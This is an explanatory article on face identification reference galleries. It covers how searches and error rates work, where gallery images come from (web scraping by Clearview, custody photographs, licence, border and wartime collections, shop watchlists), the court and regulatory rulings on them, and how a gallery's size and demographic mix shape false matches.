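# Auditing where the reference galleries of face identification systems come from

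## What a gallery is and what an audit of it would have to show

Face identification software is used to name an unknown person in a photograph, called the probe. It compares the probe with a gallery, or reference database, which is a stored collection of faces whose identities the operator already has on record. Police search galleries of booking photographs and driving-licence portraits with stills from surveillance video. Passport offices search theirs for applicants who already hold a document under another name. A watchlist is a small gallery assembled for one purpose, such as a day's police deployment or a chain of shops. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that searches now run over anything from tens of millions of images to more than 70 billion.

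A search can return only people whose pictures are in the gallery, and any of them may come up in a search for somebody else.

### One search, step by step

Enrolment adds a person to the gallery. The operator gives the software a photograph of the person and a pointer to their record. The software locates the face, crops and aligns it, and passes it through a neural network, which converts it into a list of numbers called a template, or embedding. The models tested in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) convert a face image of 112 by 112 pixels into 512 numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people.

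Commercial templates are much harder to inspect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software from most of the industry's developers, reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) that templates ranged from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes, each in its developer's own undocumented format. NIST saw no prospect of a common standard. An auditor can do very little with a file of templates without the vendor's software, and only the photographs can be moved from one vendor's system to another's.

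Many people have more than one photograph on file. The operator can keep only the latest, fuse them all into one template, or enrol each separately as though it showed a different person. NIST describes separate enrolment as very common where an operator cannot reliably tell that two photographs show the same person. The largest gallery NIST built held 26.1 million photographs of 12 million people, so "the size of the gallery" can mean either the number of people or the number of photographs.

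At search time the same network turns the probe into a template, and the system compares it with the gallery templates, which it computed in advance. Bhatta and colleagues, like many researchers, use cosine similarity. For a probe template p and a gallery template g the score is

s(p, g) = (p · g) / (‖p‖ ‖g‖),

the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows in space. A score of 1 means that the arrows point the same way. The system sorts the gallery by score, highest first. Some products index the gallery in advance so that they can skip most of the comparisons, and one of those in NIST's tests searched 12 million people in 850 microseconds on a single processor core.

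The system's output depends on two settings, a threshold and a list length. NIST illustrates this with a small invented gallery in which Pat scores 3.142, Bob 2.998, Ben 1.602 and Zeke 0.707 on a vendor-defined scale. With a threshold of 3.0, the system returns only Pat; at 3.5, it returns nobody. With a threshold of zero and a list length of four, it returns all four people for a human to review. This output is called a candidate list, and it is usual in criminal investigations, where searches are few and an examiner has time to review the results. A watchlist camera scans far more faces than anyone could review, so its operator sets a high threshold and expects an empty result most of the time.

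### Mates, strangers and error rates

Unlocking a phone with one's face is an example of verification, in which the user claims an identity and the system compares their face with the picture on file for that identity (1:1). Identification instead compares one probe with many enrolled people (1:N), and the person in the probe may not be in the gallery at all, a problem that verification does not have.

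An enrolled image of the same person as the probe is the probe's mate. A search is mate-present if the gallery holds a mate and mate-absent if it does not. NIST notes that nearly all real applications mix the two, since some people police arrest have no earlier booking photograph. It gives a cruise ship, where every passenger is on file, as a rare exception. In a mate-absent search every candidate is the wrong person, yet, as Bhatta and colleagues stress, some gallery image always ranks first. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) note in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* that someone searching with a surveillance image cannot know in advance whether the subject was ever enrolled.

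Testers describe these errors with three rates. The international standard on biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795-1, covers all three, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh's *Biometric performance testing and reporting*.

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts. If a tester runs a million such comparisons and 20 score at or above the threshold, the FMR is 0.00002.

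The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of mate-absent searches, meaning searches for people who are not in the gallery, that return at least one person at or above the threshold. If an agency runs 400 such searches and eight of them return someone, the FPIR is 8/400, or 2%. A search that returns five wrong people counts the same as a search that returns one, so NIST also reports selectivity, the average number of wrong people per mate-absent search. If those eight searches returned 20 people between them, selectivity is 20/400, or 0.05. An operator can also start from the FPIR its staff can handle. In NIST's example, a passport office receives 10,000 applications a day and its staff can review ten cases an hour, or 240 a day, so it would set its threshold to give an FPIR of 0.024. A system that always returns a candidate list of fixed length has an FPIR of 100%, because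 every search returns names.

The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person. If the right person scores below the threshold or ranks below the last candidate the reviewer checks in 15 of 500 such searches, the FNIR is 3%. NIST also counts a search as a miss when the software crashes or finds no face. The lowest FNIR in its 2019 tests was 0.038% (58 misses in 154,549 searches), with no threshold and 50 candidates for a reviewer to check.

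Raising the threshold lowers the FPIR and raises the FNIR. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, searched a gallery of 12 million people with good-quality portraits. With no threshold, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in just over 0.1% of searches. When the threshold was strict enough that only one in a thousand searches for people not in the gallery returned anybody, the two best algorithms failed to return the right person in 3 to 5% of searches for people who were in it. A vendor could advertise either error rate for the same product and gallery.

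A vendor's FMR can be even more misleading, since a buyer may take it for the chance that a search returns a false match. Grother and colleagues compare the two numbers using 331,201 mate-absent searches they ran against 12 million people, which makes almost 4 trillion comparisons. At an FPIR of 0.0025, or one search in 400, those searches produce 828 false positives, an FMR of about 1 in 5 billion. This conversion holds only for software that makes every comparison. Millions of strangers could resemble the probe in each search, so the FMR an operator needs depends on how many people it has enrolled.

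### The gallery is not the training set

A face identification system depends on two collections of faces, usually held by different organisations. The developer holds the training set, which it uses to determine the network's weights, and the operator holds the gallery. NIST reports that developers do not disclose their training images, that installed software normally stays unchanged until an upgrade, and that developers rarely retrain it on a customer's pictures. Grother and colleagues add that very often the developer never sees those pictures, except possibly when the customer uploads them to a cloud service.

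A person whose face is only in the training set cannot appear on a candidate list, because the system keeps no record of that person to return. Once the operator enrols someone by adding their template to the gallery, the next search can return them without retraining, so the gallery can change every day while the model stays the same for years. Changes to the gallery can still affect accuracy. Bhatta and colleagues call a fixed threshold unreliable because new enrolments alter the set of people who count as unknown. Some products adjust their scores automatically as the gallery grows.

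Pangelinan and colleagues deliberately kept the training photographs separate from the galleries. They trained ten copies of one face-matching network, AdaFace, on the same set of web photographs, varying only the random starting weights. They then used the copies to search nine galleries of mugshots, all of Black men, which held between 2,500 and 12,926 people with one to four images each. When the person in a good-quality probe was in the gallery, the ten copies almost always agreed on who ranked first. When the person was not, the copies ranked about four different people first, on average. Which stranger ranks first therefore depends partly on chance in training, although the gallery determines which strangers can be ranked.

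The paper uses that disagreement to test whether the person is enrolled at all, and accepts a result only if all ten copies agree. When they agreed, their result was the right person in 97 to 100% of cases. But the test also misses leads. With severely degraded probes, it recognised only 28 to 46% of searches where the person was enrolled, depending on the gallery.

NIST tests face identification software using its own photographs, both for the faces to be identified and for the gallery they are searched against, and keeps these photographs from developers. A good result is therefore strong evidence about the algorithm but no evidence about what a particular police force has loaded into its gallery.

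### What an audit can ask

An image's provenance is the record of where it came from, when, under what authority, and what has happened to it since. In a provenance audit, someone other than the operator checks that record against the gallery itself. Such a check has three questions to settle, and evidence about a gallery, whether it is a contract, an error rate or a mathematical proof, is worth as much as it helps to answer them:

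1. Did the operator obtain each image lawfully, and does the image show the person its record names?
2. Who is in the gallery, and in what proportions?
3. Is the list that the auditor sees the one the live system searches, and is it the only one?

Lawfulness depends on the jurisdiction. In its final guidelines on police use of facial recognition, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2023), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, accepts the technology only where it is necessary and proportionate and strictly complies with the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's law on police handling of personal data. The board also objects to some galleries because of their origin. EDPB's *EDPD adopts guidelines on the use of facial recognition technology* (2022) includes a call to ban police processing that relies on databases filled by mass scraping of photographs. Such a ban would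 apply however accurate the model is.

Real collections contain many inaccurate records. NIST lists images with no face, images with several people, images rotated by 90 degrees, and many kinds of clerical error. Its own mugshots included faces on T-shirts and in tattoos. The effect of these errors is easy to measure when the algorithm is good. For one leading algorithm, on a gallery of 12 million people with one photograph each, the miss rate within the top 50 candidates fell from 0.25% to 0.08% when NIST removed the known non-faces, profile views and mislabelled identities. Most of the apparent misses by the software were therefore due to bad data. A wrong name does more harm than an unusable picture, because if one man's photograph is filed under another man's record, a perfect match leads investigators to the wrong man.

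The total number of people enrolled is too crude a description of who is in a gallery. Argueta and colleagues observe that accuracy depends most directly on how many enrolled people belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe. Doubling the number of men makes searches for men less accurate but barely affects searches for women. An auditor would want counts of both people and images by group. It would also help to know who is missing from the gallery, since that determines how many searches are mate-absent.

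An auditor's findings about the origins or proportions of a gallery hold only for the list the auditor examined, and they may be out of date within a day. Operators of other systems have shown auditors a cleaner version than the public sees. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators ran in its advertisement library and deleted the scam advertisements those searches would find. A gallery can also stop matching its records without any bad faith. The live system compares templates, so if staff delete a photograph but leave its template in place, the person is gone from the list of images but still comes up in searches.

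Proving that no other gallery exists is harder still. An auditor can confirm that someone is enrolled by finding one entry, and even an outsider who can only run searches may be able to infer it from the results, a technique called membership inference. To rule out a second gallery, or an arrangement to send probes to another agency that searches its own gallery, an auditor must know everything the system can reach, and usually only the operator knows that.

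## Where enrolled images come from

Operators rarely publish where their gallery images came from. Most of what outsiders know comes from court judgments, regulators' orders, leaked files and vendors' advertising. These documents describe how operators add images to a gallery much better than how, or whether, they remove them.

### Scraping the web

Clearview AI, a New York company founded in 2017, sells searches of a gallery it built from other people's websites. Its crawler copies each face it finds on public pages, including those on YouTube, Instagram and Facebook, along with the page's title, description and link. The software computes a template from the face, and the company keeps the face, template and page details indefinitely, as Justice Iyer explained in the Court of Appeal for British Columbia's *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026).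 A client who uploads a photograph gets back every stored face with a matching template, each with a link to the page it came from.

The client then works out the person's identity from the linked pages. The judges in the Seventh Circuit's *In re* (2026), a US federal appeal over a settlement with Clearview, noted that those pages can also reveal someone's relationships, politics and religion. The link helps an auditor by showing where the crawler found the picture, but it doesn't show who uploaded it, whether the person in it agreed, or whether the page names the right person. If the website later takes the page down, the link stops working, but Clearview still has the face.

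Clearview AI's vendor listing on the police trade site Officer.com names news media, mugshot websites, public social media and "many other open sources" as the sources of the company's images. Mugshot websites republish police booking photographs, so a photograph that a police force has deleted from its own records can remain in Clearview's.

Nearly every figure for the size of Clearview's gallery comes from the company. The British Columbia court put it at three billion in 2017, which would mean the company gathered them all in its first year, and the court called them images in one paragraph of the judgment and individuals in another. The New York Times reported the same figure in January 2020. The company claimed 10 billion images in October 2021 and 20 billion in the spring of 2022. The gallery passed 40 billion in late 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion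 reference images in facial recognition database*, and the trade publication's current company profile, *Clearview AI*, lists more than 70 billion. That is over eight images for every person alive, though nobody outside the company knows how many people they show.

PimEyes, a face search engine that started in Poland, sells a similar service to the general public. A user uploads a photo of a face, sees matching pictures from around the web, and pays a subscription to learn which pages they appear on. The company says that it leaves out social media and that people should use it to look for their own pictures, but it doesn't check that the uploaded face belongs to the user. In 2023 it began blocking searches for children's faces. To opt out of its results, a person must send it a photograph and a copy of an identity document. PimEyes then suppresses the pictures that its software recognises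 as the same person, but any that the software misses can still appear in results.

Clearview defends its collection by saying the images are already public. It told Canadian regulators that it gives police a quick and accurate investigative tool, that its purpose is legitimate even though people posted their pictures for other reasons, and that any harm to a person comes from what the police do. In the US it has also claimed a First Amendment right to collect public information. Google, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and LinkedIn all sent letters demanding that it stop collecting images from their sites, but it continued.

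### The rulings against Clearview and what came of them

Canadian regulators and courts have examined the "public images" defence most closely. The federal privacy commissioner and those of British Columbia, Alberta and Québec concluded in February 2021 that Clearview had broken the law in all four jurisdictions. British Columbia's law lets companies collect personal information without consent from a publication "available to the public", and gives magazines, books and newspapers as examples. Clearview argued that this covered any public web page. The commissioners answered that people keep some control over what they post on social media, and that Clearview's reading would take that control away. The appeal court found this reasonable in February 2026, adding that social network users, unlike newspaper readers, create most of the content they see there.

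The commissioners also rejected Clearview's purpose. People had posted their pictures for social reasons, and Clearview collected them without the website operators' knowledge. Its searches could expose people to embarrassment or prosecution, although the vast majority would never be implicated in a crime. The commissioners considered the data extremely sensitive, partly because a face changes little over a lifetime and partly because the gallery included children.

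British Columbia's commissioner then ordered Clearview to stop offering the service there, and to make "best efforts" to stop collecting residents' faces and delete the ones it had. Clearview had already left the Canadian market in July 2020, but it said it could not comply with the rest of the order because it had no way to restrict its crawler by geography. In Illinois, the company had agreed to stop acquiring residents' faces and to exclude those already stored from searches. The commissioner asked it to do something similar for British Columbia, and Clearview replied that it could not, without giving a reason.

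If Clearview cannot tell which faces belong to British Columbians, it also cannot tell an auditor how many it holds, and nobody could check that it had deleted them. Under the Illinois arrangement, blocking a face from searches leaves the image and template on the server, and a client's search would return the same empty result whether the company had deleted the face or only hidden it. In April 2026, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear a further appeal. The docket in *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) lists written arguments up to 1 June and no decision on that request as of early June.

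The British case has been almost entirely about jurisdiction. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. It found, among other breaches, that the company had failed to tell people it was processing their data, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal against First-tier Tribunal*. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal held that the ICO had no power to act because Clearview served foreign police and governments. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), and sent the case back for a hearing on the substance.

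Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case over three days in October 2026. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, a notice from the barristers' chambers involved, lists the territorial reach of European data protection law among the issues. That law covers a company based abroad if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people inside the territory. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reported that Clearview denies monitoring anyone and says a deletion order could end its business. Clearview also argues that if its clients do the monitoring, the work falls outside British law because those clients are foreign states. Privacy International, a campaign group that intervened on the regulator's side, replied that only states can claim such protection. Rijo (2026),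 in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, took this account of Clearview's argument from the group's submission, so it is an advocate's version. More than four years after the fine, the tribunals had still not decided whether the collection itself was lawful.

Elsewhere in Europe, Clearview has mostly not appealed. The French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities have fined it about €100 million in total, and several have issued bans, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group that brought some of the original complaints. The Dutch fine, in September 2024, was €30.5 million. noyb says Clearview neither challenged these decisions nor complied with them. The company has no office in the EU, and The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports noyb's statement that the fines remain unpaid. In October 2025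 noyb asked Austrian prosecutors to bring criminal charges against Clearview and its managers, which could put the managers at personal legal risk if they travelled to Europe. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), a Czech article on Clearview and PimEyes, calls the case a test of whether Europe can enforce its data protection rights, and says it is going badly.

American law has limited who may search Clearview's gallery but has left most of its contents in place. In 2022 the American Civil Liberties Union won a settlement under Illinois's biometric data statute. The settlement bars Clearview from giving private parties access unless it complies with the statute, and it lets Illinois residents opt out. A separate class action covered everyone in the country whose data is or was in the gallery. To settle it, the company agreed to pay the class the equivalent of a 23% stake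 in the business, but accepted no new limits on its operations. The Seventh Circuit threw out that settlement in July 2026, but only because nobody had represented people outside the four states whose residents would get more. Those people would have received one share each, compared with ten for Illinois residents. The judges saw no inherent problem in a settlement that did not restrict the scraping, and noted that the plaintiffs alleged no hacking or deception, only the copying of pictures already online.

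Clearview has therefore stopped selling in several countries and now serves only government agencies and their contractors in the US. Over the same years, its gallery grew more than twentyfold, by the company's own count.

### The EU ban on untargeted scraping

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases through the untargeted scraping" of faces from the internet or CCTV footage. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rule has no exception for police, although the Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

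The European Commission explained "untargeted" in guidelines it published the same month. A tool is untargeted if it gathers as many faces as it can without looking for anyone in particular. A tool that collects pictures of one named suspect, or of a defined group such as the victims of a crime, is targeted, and the ban does not cover it. The Commission also excludes from the ban scraping without AI, scraping of other biometric data such as voices, and collections of faces used only to train or test a model, not to identify anyone.

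These limits matter for an audit because a finished gallery does not show whether its owner collected the faces one target at a time or without specific targets, and an operator can argue that a long series of targeted searches does not count as untargeted. An auditor would need the crawler's instructions and logs to tell the difference. The ban's wording also applies to the system that builds the database. It is debatable whether a police force "uses" that system when it only searches the database, so the ban is narrower than the one that EU data protection authorities sought in 2022 on police use of scraped databases. The general data protection rules still apply to such searches.

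### Booking photographs

Police have a much simpler claim to the pictures they take themselves. In England and Wales, a statute lets officers photograph a person in custody without consent. The arresting force usually takes fingerprints at the same time, which gives the name on the record some independent support that a caption on a web page lacks. Problems arise when the force drops the case but keeps the picture.

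The Police National Database, which pools records from UK forces, held more than 19 million custody images by 2025. Facial recognition could search about 16 million of them, and these made up its gallery. Both figures count images rather than people.

In 2012 the High Court heard a challenge from two people the Metropolitan Police in London had arrested and photographed. One was a woman officers had stopped for cycling on a footpath, and the other was a 12-year-old boy suspected of rape. Neither was prosecuted, but the force refused to delete their photographs because national policy let it keep them for at least six years, and possibly much longer, whatever the outcome of the case. The court held that this breached the right to private life, because the policy took too little account of the difference between convicted and unconvicted people. It did not order mass deletion, but gave the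 police time to write a new policy, which it said should take months, not years.

The Home Office published its review in 2017, almost five years later. Since then, people without a conviction have been able to ask the police force to delete their custody images, and the force should normally agree. It doesn't have to delete anything unless they ask, and many don't know they can. By 2017, Parliament had already required police to delete the DNA profiles and fingerprints of most unconvicted people without a request, but it had made no such rule for facial images. Ministers told a parliamentary committee in 2018 that staff would have to go through the images by hand, because the forces' computer systems could not automatically link custody images to the outcome of a case.

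An operator cannot apply a rule that depends on whether the police charged, convicted or released a person if the gallery doesn't record it. Police defend keeping the pictures on the grounds that people come back into contact with them, and that an old booking photograph may be the only one they have of a suspect. The FBI keeps photographs in its criminal gallery until the person would be 110 years old, or for seven years after it learns of their death, unless a court or the submitting agency has them removed.

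### Licence, passport and border photographs

Booking photographs come from police matters, but governments also let investigators search portraits that people provided in order to drive or travel. Researchers at Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology estimated in 2016 that police face recognition networks covered about 117 million American adults, roughly half, and that at least 26 states allowed searches of driving-licence photographs. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined the FBI's role the same year. In 2019 the Georgetown researchers published records of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) requesting such searches in Utah, Vermont and Washington, three states that let undocumented immigrants apply for permission to drive. Applying in effect enrolled these immigrants in galleries that ICE, which might deport them, could ask to search.

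The agencies answer that the government already holds these images lawfully, that a search produces only a lead for an examiner, and that licence offices already run face recognition to catch people who apply under two names. The portraits are also good data because they are frontal and well lit, and an official has checked the name. But nobody can drive legally without having this portrait taken, so consent means little, and drivers cannot have it deleted on request while the licence is valid.

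British police have begun to search passport portraits too. The campaign groups Privacy International and Big Brother Watch reported in August 2025 that these searches rose from two in 2020 to 417 in 2023. Searches of the immigration database rose from 16 in 2023 to 102 in 2024. Police search custody images far more often, but most people in the passport and immigration databases have never been arrested.

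At borders, the state takes the picture itself. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) photographs travellers and compares them with a gallery of passport, visa and earlier border photographs. CBP says it deletes new pictures of US citizens within 12 hours, while those of most foreign visitors are kept in a homeland security database for up to 75 years. The EU's Entry/Exit System, which opened in October 2025, stores face images and fingerprints of short-stay visitors for three years after their last exit, and lets police search them in cases of terrorism and serious crime.

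ICE agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people on the street by searching photographs collected at the American border. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app returns a name, date of birth and immigration details. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025 and reported from internal documents that it could search some 200 million images. The app drew on CBP's traveller photographs and records of people stopped by border officers, and it linked to State Department, FBI and state records. According to a privacy document 404 Media obtained, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the new photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens. The Department of Homeland Security called the app lawful and said that it searched limited government immigration data and did not scrape social media.

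That answer addresses scraping but not the purposes for which the government took the photographs. A citizen photographed on returning from holiday had no reason to expect the picture to be used in a face search on a pavement years later. ICE also buys access to Clearview, so its agents can search both government and scraped photographs. A leaked list of the agency's tools, which Techdirt discussed in July 2026, included facial recognition apps and dozens of other products.

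### Faces taken in war and occupation

During the war in Afghanistan, US forces and the Afghan government collected fingerprints, iris scans and face photographs from detainees, recruits, job applicants and villagers, often with handheld devices. Commanders wanted to identify bomb-makers from the prints they left and to keep insurgents out of the army and police. When the Taliban took power in August 2021, The Intercept reported that they had seized some of the devices. MIT Technology Review found that the payroll system for Afghan soldiers and police held about half a million records, each with at least 40 items of personal information, and had no deletion policy, even for a Taliban takeover.

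The following year, members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, bought several of the American devices on eBay. One cost $68 and still held names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq. The buyers could see more of this collection than any of the people in it ever had. The device had last been used near Kandahar in 2012.

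The Israeli army built a gallery of the people it controls in the occupied West Bank. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that soldiers had photographed Palestinians with a phone app called Blue Wolf, and that units competed for prizes for taking the most pictures. In 2023 Amnesty International described a second system, Red Wolf, which scanned everyone who passed through checkpoints in Hebron and enrolled any face it did not recognise. Residents could avoid enrolment only by not passing through. The army has described its work there as routine security operations, part of fighting terrorism and improving life for Palestinians. No outside body can check what the army keeps.

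Scraped galleries have also been used in war. When Clearview offered its service to Ukraine's defence ministry in March 2022, it held two billion images from Russian social media, and it later focused more on Eastern European sites, including the Russian network OK.ru. Biometric Update's report on the 40 billion images describes 18 Ukrainian agencies using the service and the identification of more than 230,000 Russian soldiers, and quotes a deputy interior minister who called it the country's "secret weapon". The case for scraping is as strong here as anywhere, since Ukraine was identifying the soldiers and the dead of an invading army, but the crawler copied the faces of those soldiers' friends and relatives in the same way.

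### Who chooses the names on a watchlist

Most of these galleries grow by default, as people are arrested, travel or post pictures. But someone has to choose the entries on a watchlist, individually or by category, so the main provenance question is who made those choices and what limited them.

South Wales Police lost a court case in 2020 over its use of face recognition. The force had scanned crowds from vans and compared the faces with lists of 400 to 800 people, taken from its custody images. The lists included wanted people and suspects, but also vulnerable people and anyone the force wanted intelligence about. Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident whom the cameras had probably scanned, sued with the support of the rights group Liberty. The Court of Appeal held that the rules left individual officers too much choice over whom to put on the list and where to send the vans. National guidance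 in 2022 then set out which categories of people forces may include and required a senior officer to authorise each deployment.

London's Metropolitan Police now makes a new list for each deployment, often with more than 10,000 people on it, and says it deletes the list within 24 hours. It defends the practice by citing its results, including 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. Deleting the list keeps people from staying on it indefinitely, but it also means that anyone who later wants to know why facial recognition led police to stop them depends entirely on the force's other records.

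In retail systems, shop staff choose whom to enrol. Facewatch, a British company, lets retailers submit a suspected thief's picture and a statement of what happened, then alerts other subscribing shops when that face appears. The ICO investigated and accepted in 2023 that preventing crime was a legitimate purpose, but only after the company had agreed to concentrate on repeat or serious offenders and to keep vulnerable people off the list. People can be listed without a conviction, and the police often don't know of them.

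The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid enrolled tens of thousands of people in this way between 2012 and 2020, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Employees took the pictures from security cameras and their own phones, and many were of poor quality, which contributed to false alarms about customers. In December 2023 the commission banned the company for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. It also ordered Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell the outside companies that had received them to do the same.

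## How the size and mix of a gallery produce false matches

Every face an operator adds to a gallery, whether from a web crawler, a custody suite or a shop's camera, gives later searches one more chance to return the wrong person. An auditor who knows the software's error rates and how many people of each group are enrolled can estimate the risk of a false match, and who bears it, with a short calculation that doesn't require access to the system.

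### One gallery and one error rate

Suppose the person in the probe is not in the gallery, and the system compares the probe with each of N enrolled people. Each comparison correctly falls short of the threshold with probability 1 − FMR, and the search returns nobody only if all N of them do. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of that is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times, and the FPIR is the chance of anything else:

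FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

*The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch, 2021) takes its formula for the false positive identification rate (FPIR) from a report that John Daugman published in 2000. When the gallery size (N) multiplied by the false match rate (FMR) is far below 1, the FPIR is roughly N × FMR, so a gallery ten times as large produces about ten times as many false positives. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of a casino with a watchlist of 500 known cheats and software with an FMR of one in a million. One honest visitor in 2,000 sets off an alarm, so with 10,000 visitors a day the casino has five false alarms a day.

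Multiplying gallery size by the false match rate (FMR) overstates the chance of a false match when the gallery is large. With a million people and an FMR of one in a million, multiplying gives 100%, while the full formula gives 63%. The chance rises more slowly as the gallery grows because a search with several false matches still counts once.

### Two groups in one gallery

A single FMR hides large differences between pairs of people. NIST finds that a probe is perhaps 10 to 100 times less likely to produce a false match with someone from another part of the world, or of the other sex, than with someone from its own group. Sex, skin tone and general face shape change little between photographs of the same person, so they help to identify people. Training therefore encourages the network to encode these features, and its encodings of two strangers who share them tend to be closer together.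 *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) examines how far commercial software relies on them.

The formula therefore needs a separate FMR for each pair of groups. Write FMR(x, y) for the rate at which a probe from group x falsely matches an enrolled person from group y, and N(y) for the number of people enrolled from group y. Then

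FPIR(x) = 1 − ∏ (1 − FMR(x, y))^N(y),

where the product runs over every group y, including x itself. If FMR(x, y) were the same for all pairs, this would reduce to the first formula and the mix of the gallery would make no difference. According to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, that is widely thought to be the case for fingerprints and irises.

Suppose that the FMR is one in a million between two people from the same group and one in ten million between people from different groups, and that the gallery contains two groups, A and B. In a gallery of 100,000 people, 80% of them from A, the FPIR for a probe from A is

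1 − (1 − 0.000001)^80,000 × (1 − 0.0000001)^20,000 = 7.9%.

The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Gallery | Enrolled from A | Enrolled from B | FPIR for A | FPIR for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, balanced | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 100,000, 80/20 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000, 80/20 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 56% | 24% |

A 1:1 test would find this software equally accurate for both groups. Testers usually measure FMR by comparing people of the same sex and similar age and ethnicity, so they would get one in a million for both A and B. The inequality appears only when someone loads a gallery. Researchers call this the watchlist imbalance effect. Drozdowski and colleagues credit Yevgeniy Sirotin and Arun Vemury with first pointing it out, in March 2021.

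In the table, the ratio of A's FPIR to B's falls as the gallery grows, from nearly three to one at 100,000 people to a little over two to one at a million. With ten million people, the FPIR would be over 99% for A and 94% for B. An operator could then correctly report that its system treated the two groups almost equally, but only because almost every search would return a wrong person.

A smaller group in a gallery can have a higher FPIR than a larger one. In another NIST example, a gallery holds 80,000 men and 20,000 women, and the FMR is one in 100,000 between women but one in ten million between men. The resulting FPIR is 18% for women and 0.8% for men. To predict who will be wrongly matched, an auditor therefore needs the software's FMR for each pair of groups as well as a count of people by group. NIST publishes these FMRs only for the algorithms that developers submit to it.

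### Who is searched, and who is named

The FPIR is a rate per search, so the number of false positives also depends on whose faces the operator searches for. If the operator of the 80/20 gallery of 100,000 runs 1,000 searches for people who are not in it, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, about 63 of the searches from A and five or six from B return a false match. Group B accounts for a fifth of the searches but only 8% of the false positives.

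A false match involves two people, but the FPIR measures the risk only to the one in the probe. At a football ground, that person is usually the one harmed, because stewards stop the passer-by whose face the camera scanned. In a police search with a still from a surveillance camera, the enrolled person is more often harmed, because officers now have their name. Under the same assumptions, an enrolled person's risk is the number of searches from each group multiplied by the relevant FMR, summed over the groups. Over those 1,000 searches, it is 0.082% for someone enrolled from A and 0.028% for someone from B. Adding other people to the gallery changes neither figure while the threshold stays the same. Running more searches for people who look like an enrolled person raises that person's risk, so an auditor needs the search log as well as the gallery to assess it.

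### Testing the formula on booking photographs

Drozdowski and colleagues tested the group formula on photographs from MORPH, a research collection of US booking photographs. It comes with each person's sex, race and age from public records, and its creators meant it for studying how faces age. Pangelinan and colleagues built their galleries from a later version. Drozdowski and colleagues kept about 13,000 people whose pictures came close to passport standard, and used ArcFace, an open-source matching model. They set the threshold for an overall FMR of one in a thousand, and then measured the FMR within and between groups:

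| Comparison | FMR |
|---|---|
| Woman with woman | 0.414% |
| Man with man | 0.115% |
| Woman with man | 0.031% |
| Dark-skinned with dark-skinned | 0.166% |
| Light-skinned with light-skinned | 0.021% |
| Dark-skinned with light-skinned | 0.004% |

They filled galleries of up to 2,000 people at random, with each sex making up 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the total, did the same for skin tone, and repeated the experiment ten times. In balanced galleries, women had a higher false positive rate than men, as their higher false match rate would suggest. The gap was wider in galleries with more women. The two false positive rates were nearly identical in galleries that were 75% men, and men had the higher rate in galleries that were 90% men. Based on the measured false match rates, the two sexes would have equal false positive rates for this model and threshold in a gallery with about 18% women.

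The formula predicted the actual rates badly. For a balanced gallery of 2,000, it gives an FPIR of about 99% for women and 77% for men, but the experiment produced about 77% and 56%. The formula predicted the ratio between the groups much better, giving 1.3 against a measured 1.4, and its ratios were also close for the other mixes. For light-skinned people, it instead underestimated the FPIR by up to 14 percentage points.

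Part of the overestimate probably comes from assuming that all probes have the same FMR. Some faces resemble many others and produce more false matches. Suppose that half the probes have an FMR of two in a million and the other half never match a stranger. The average is still one in a million, but in a gallery of a million people the FPIR is 43%, not 63%. For a given average FMR, such differences can only lower the FPIR, so they can't explain the underestimate for light-skinned people. Drozdowski and colleagues suggest that it comes from the group's very low FMR or from a few lookalikes in the data.

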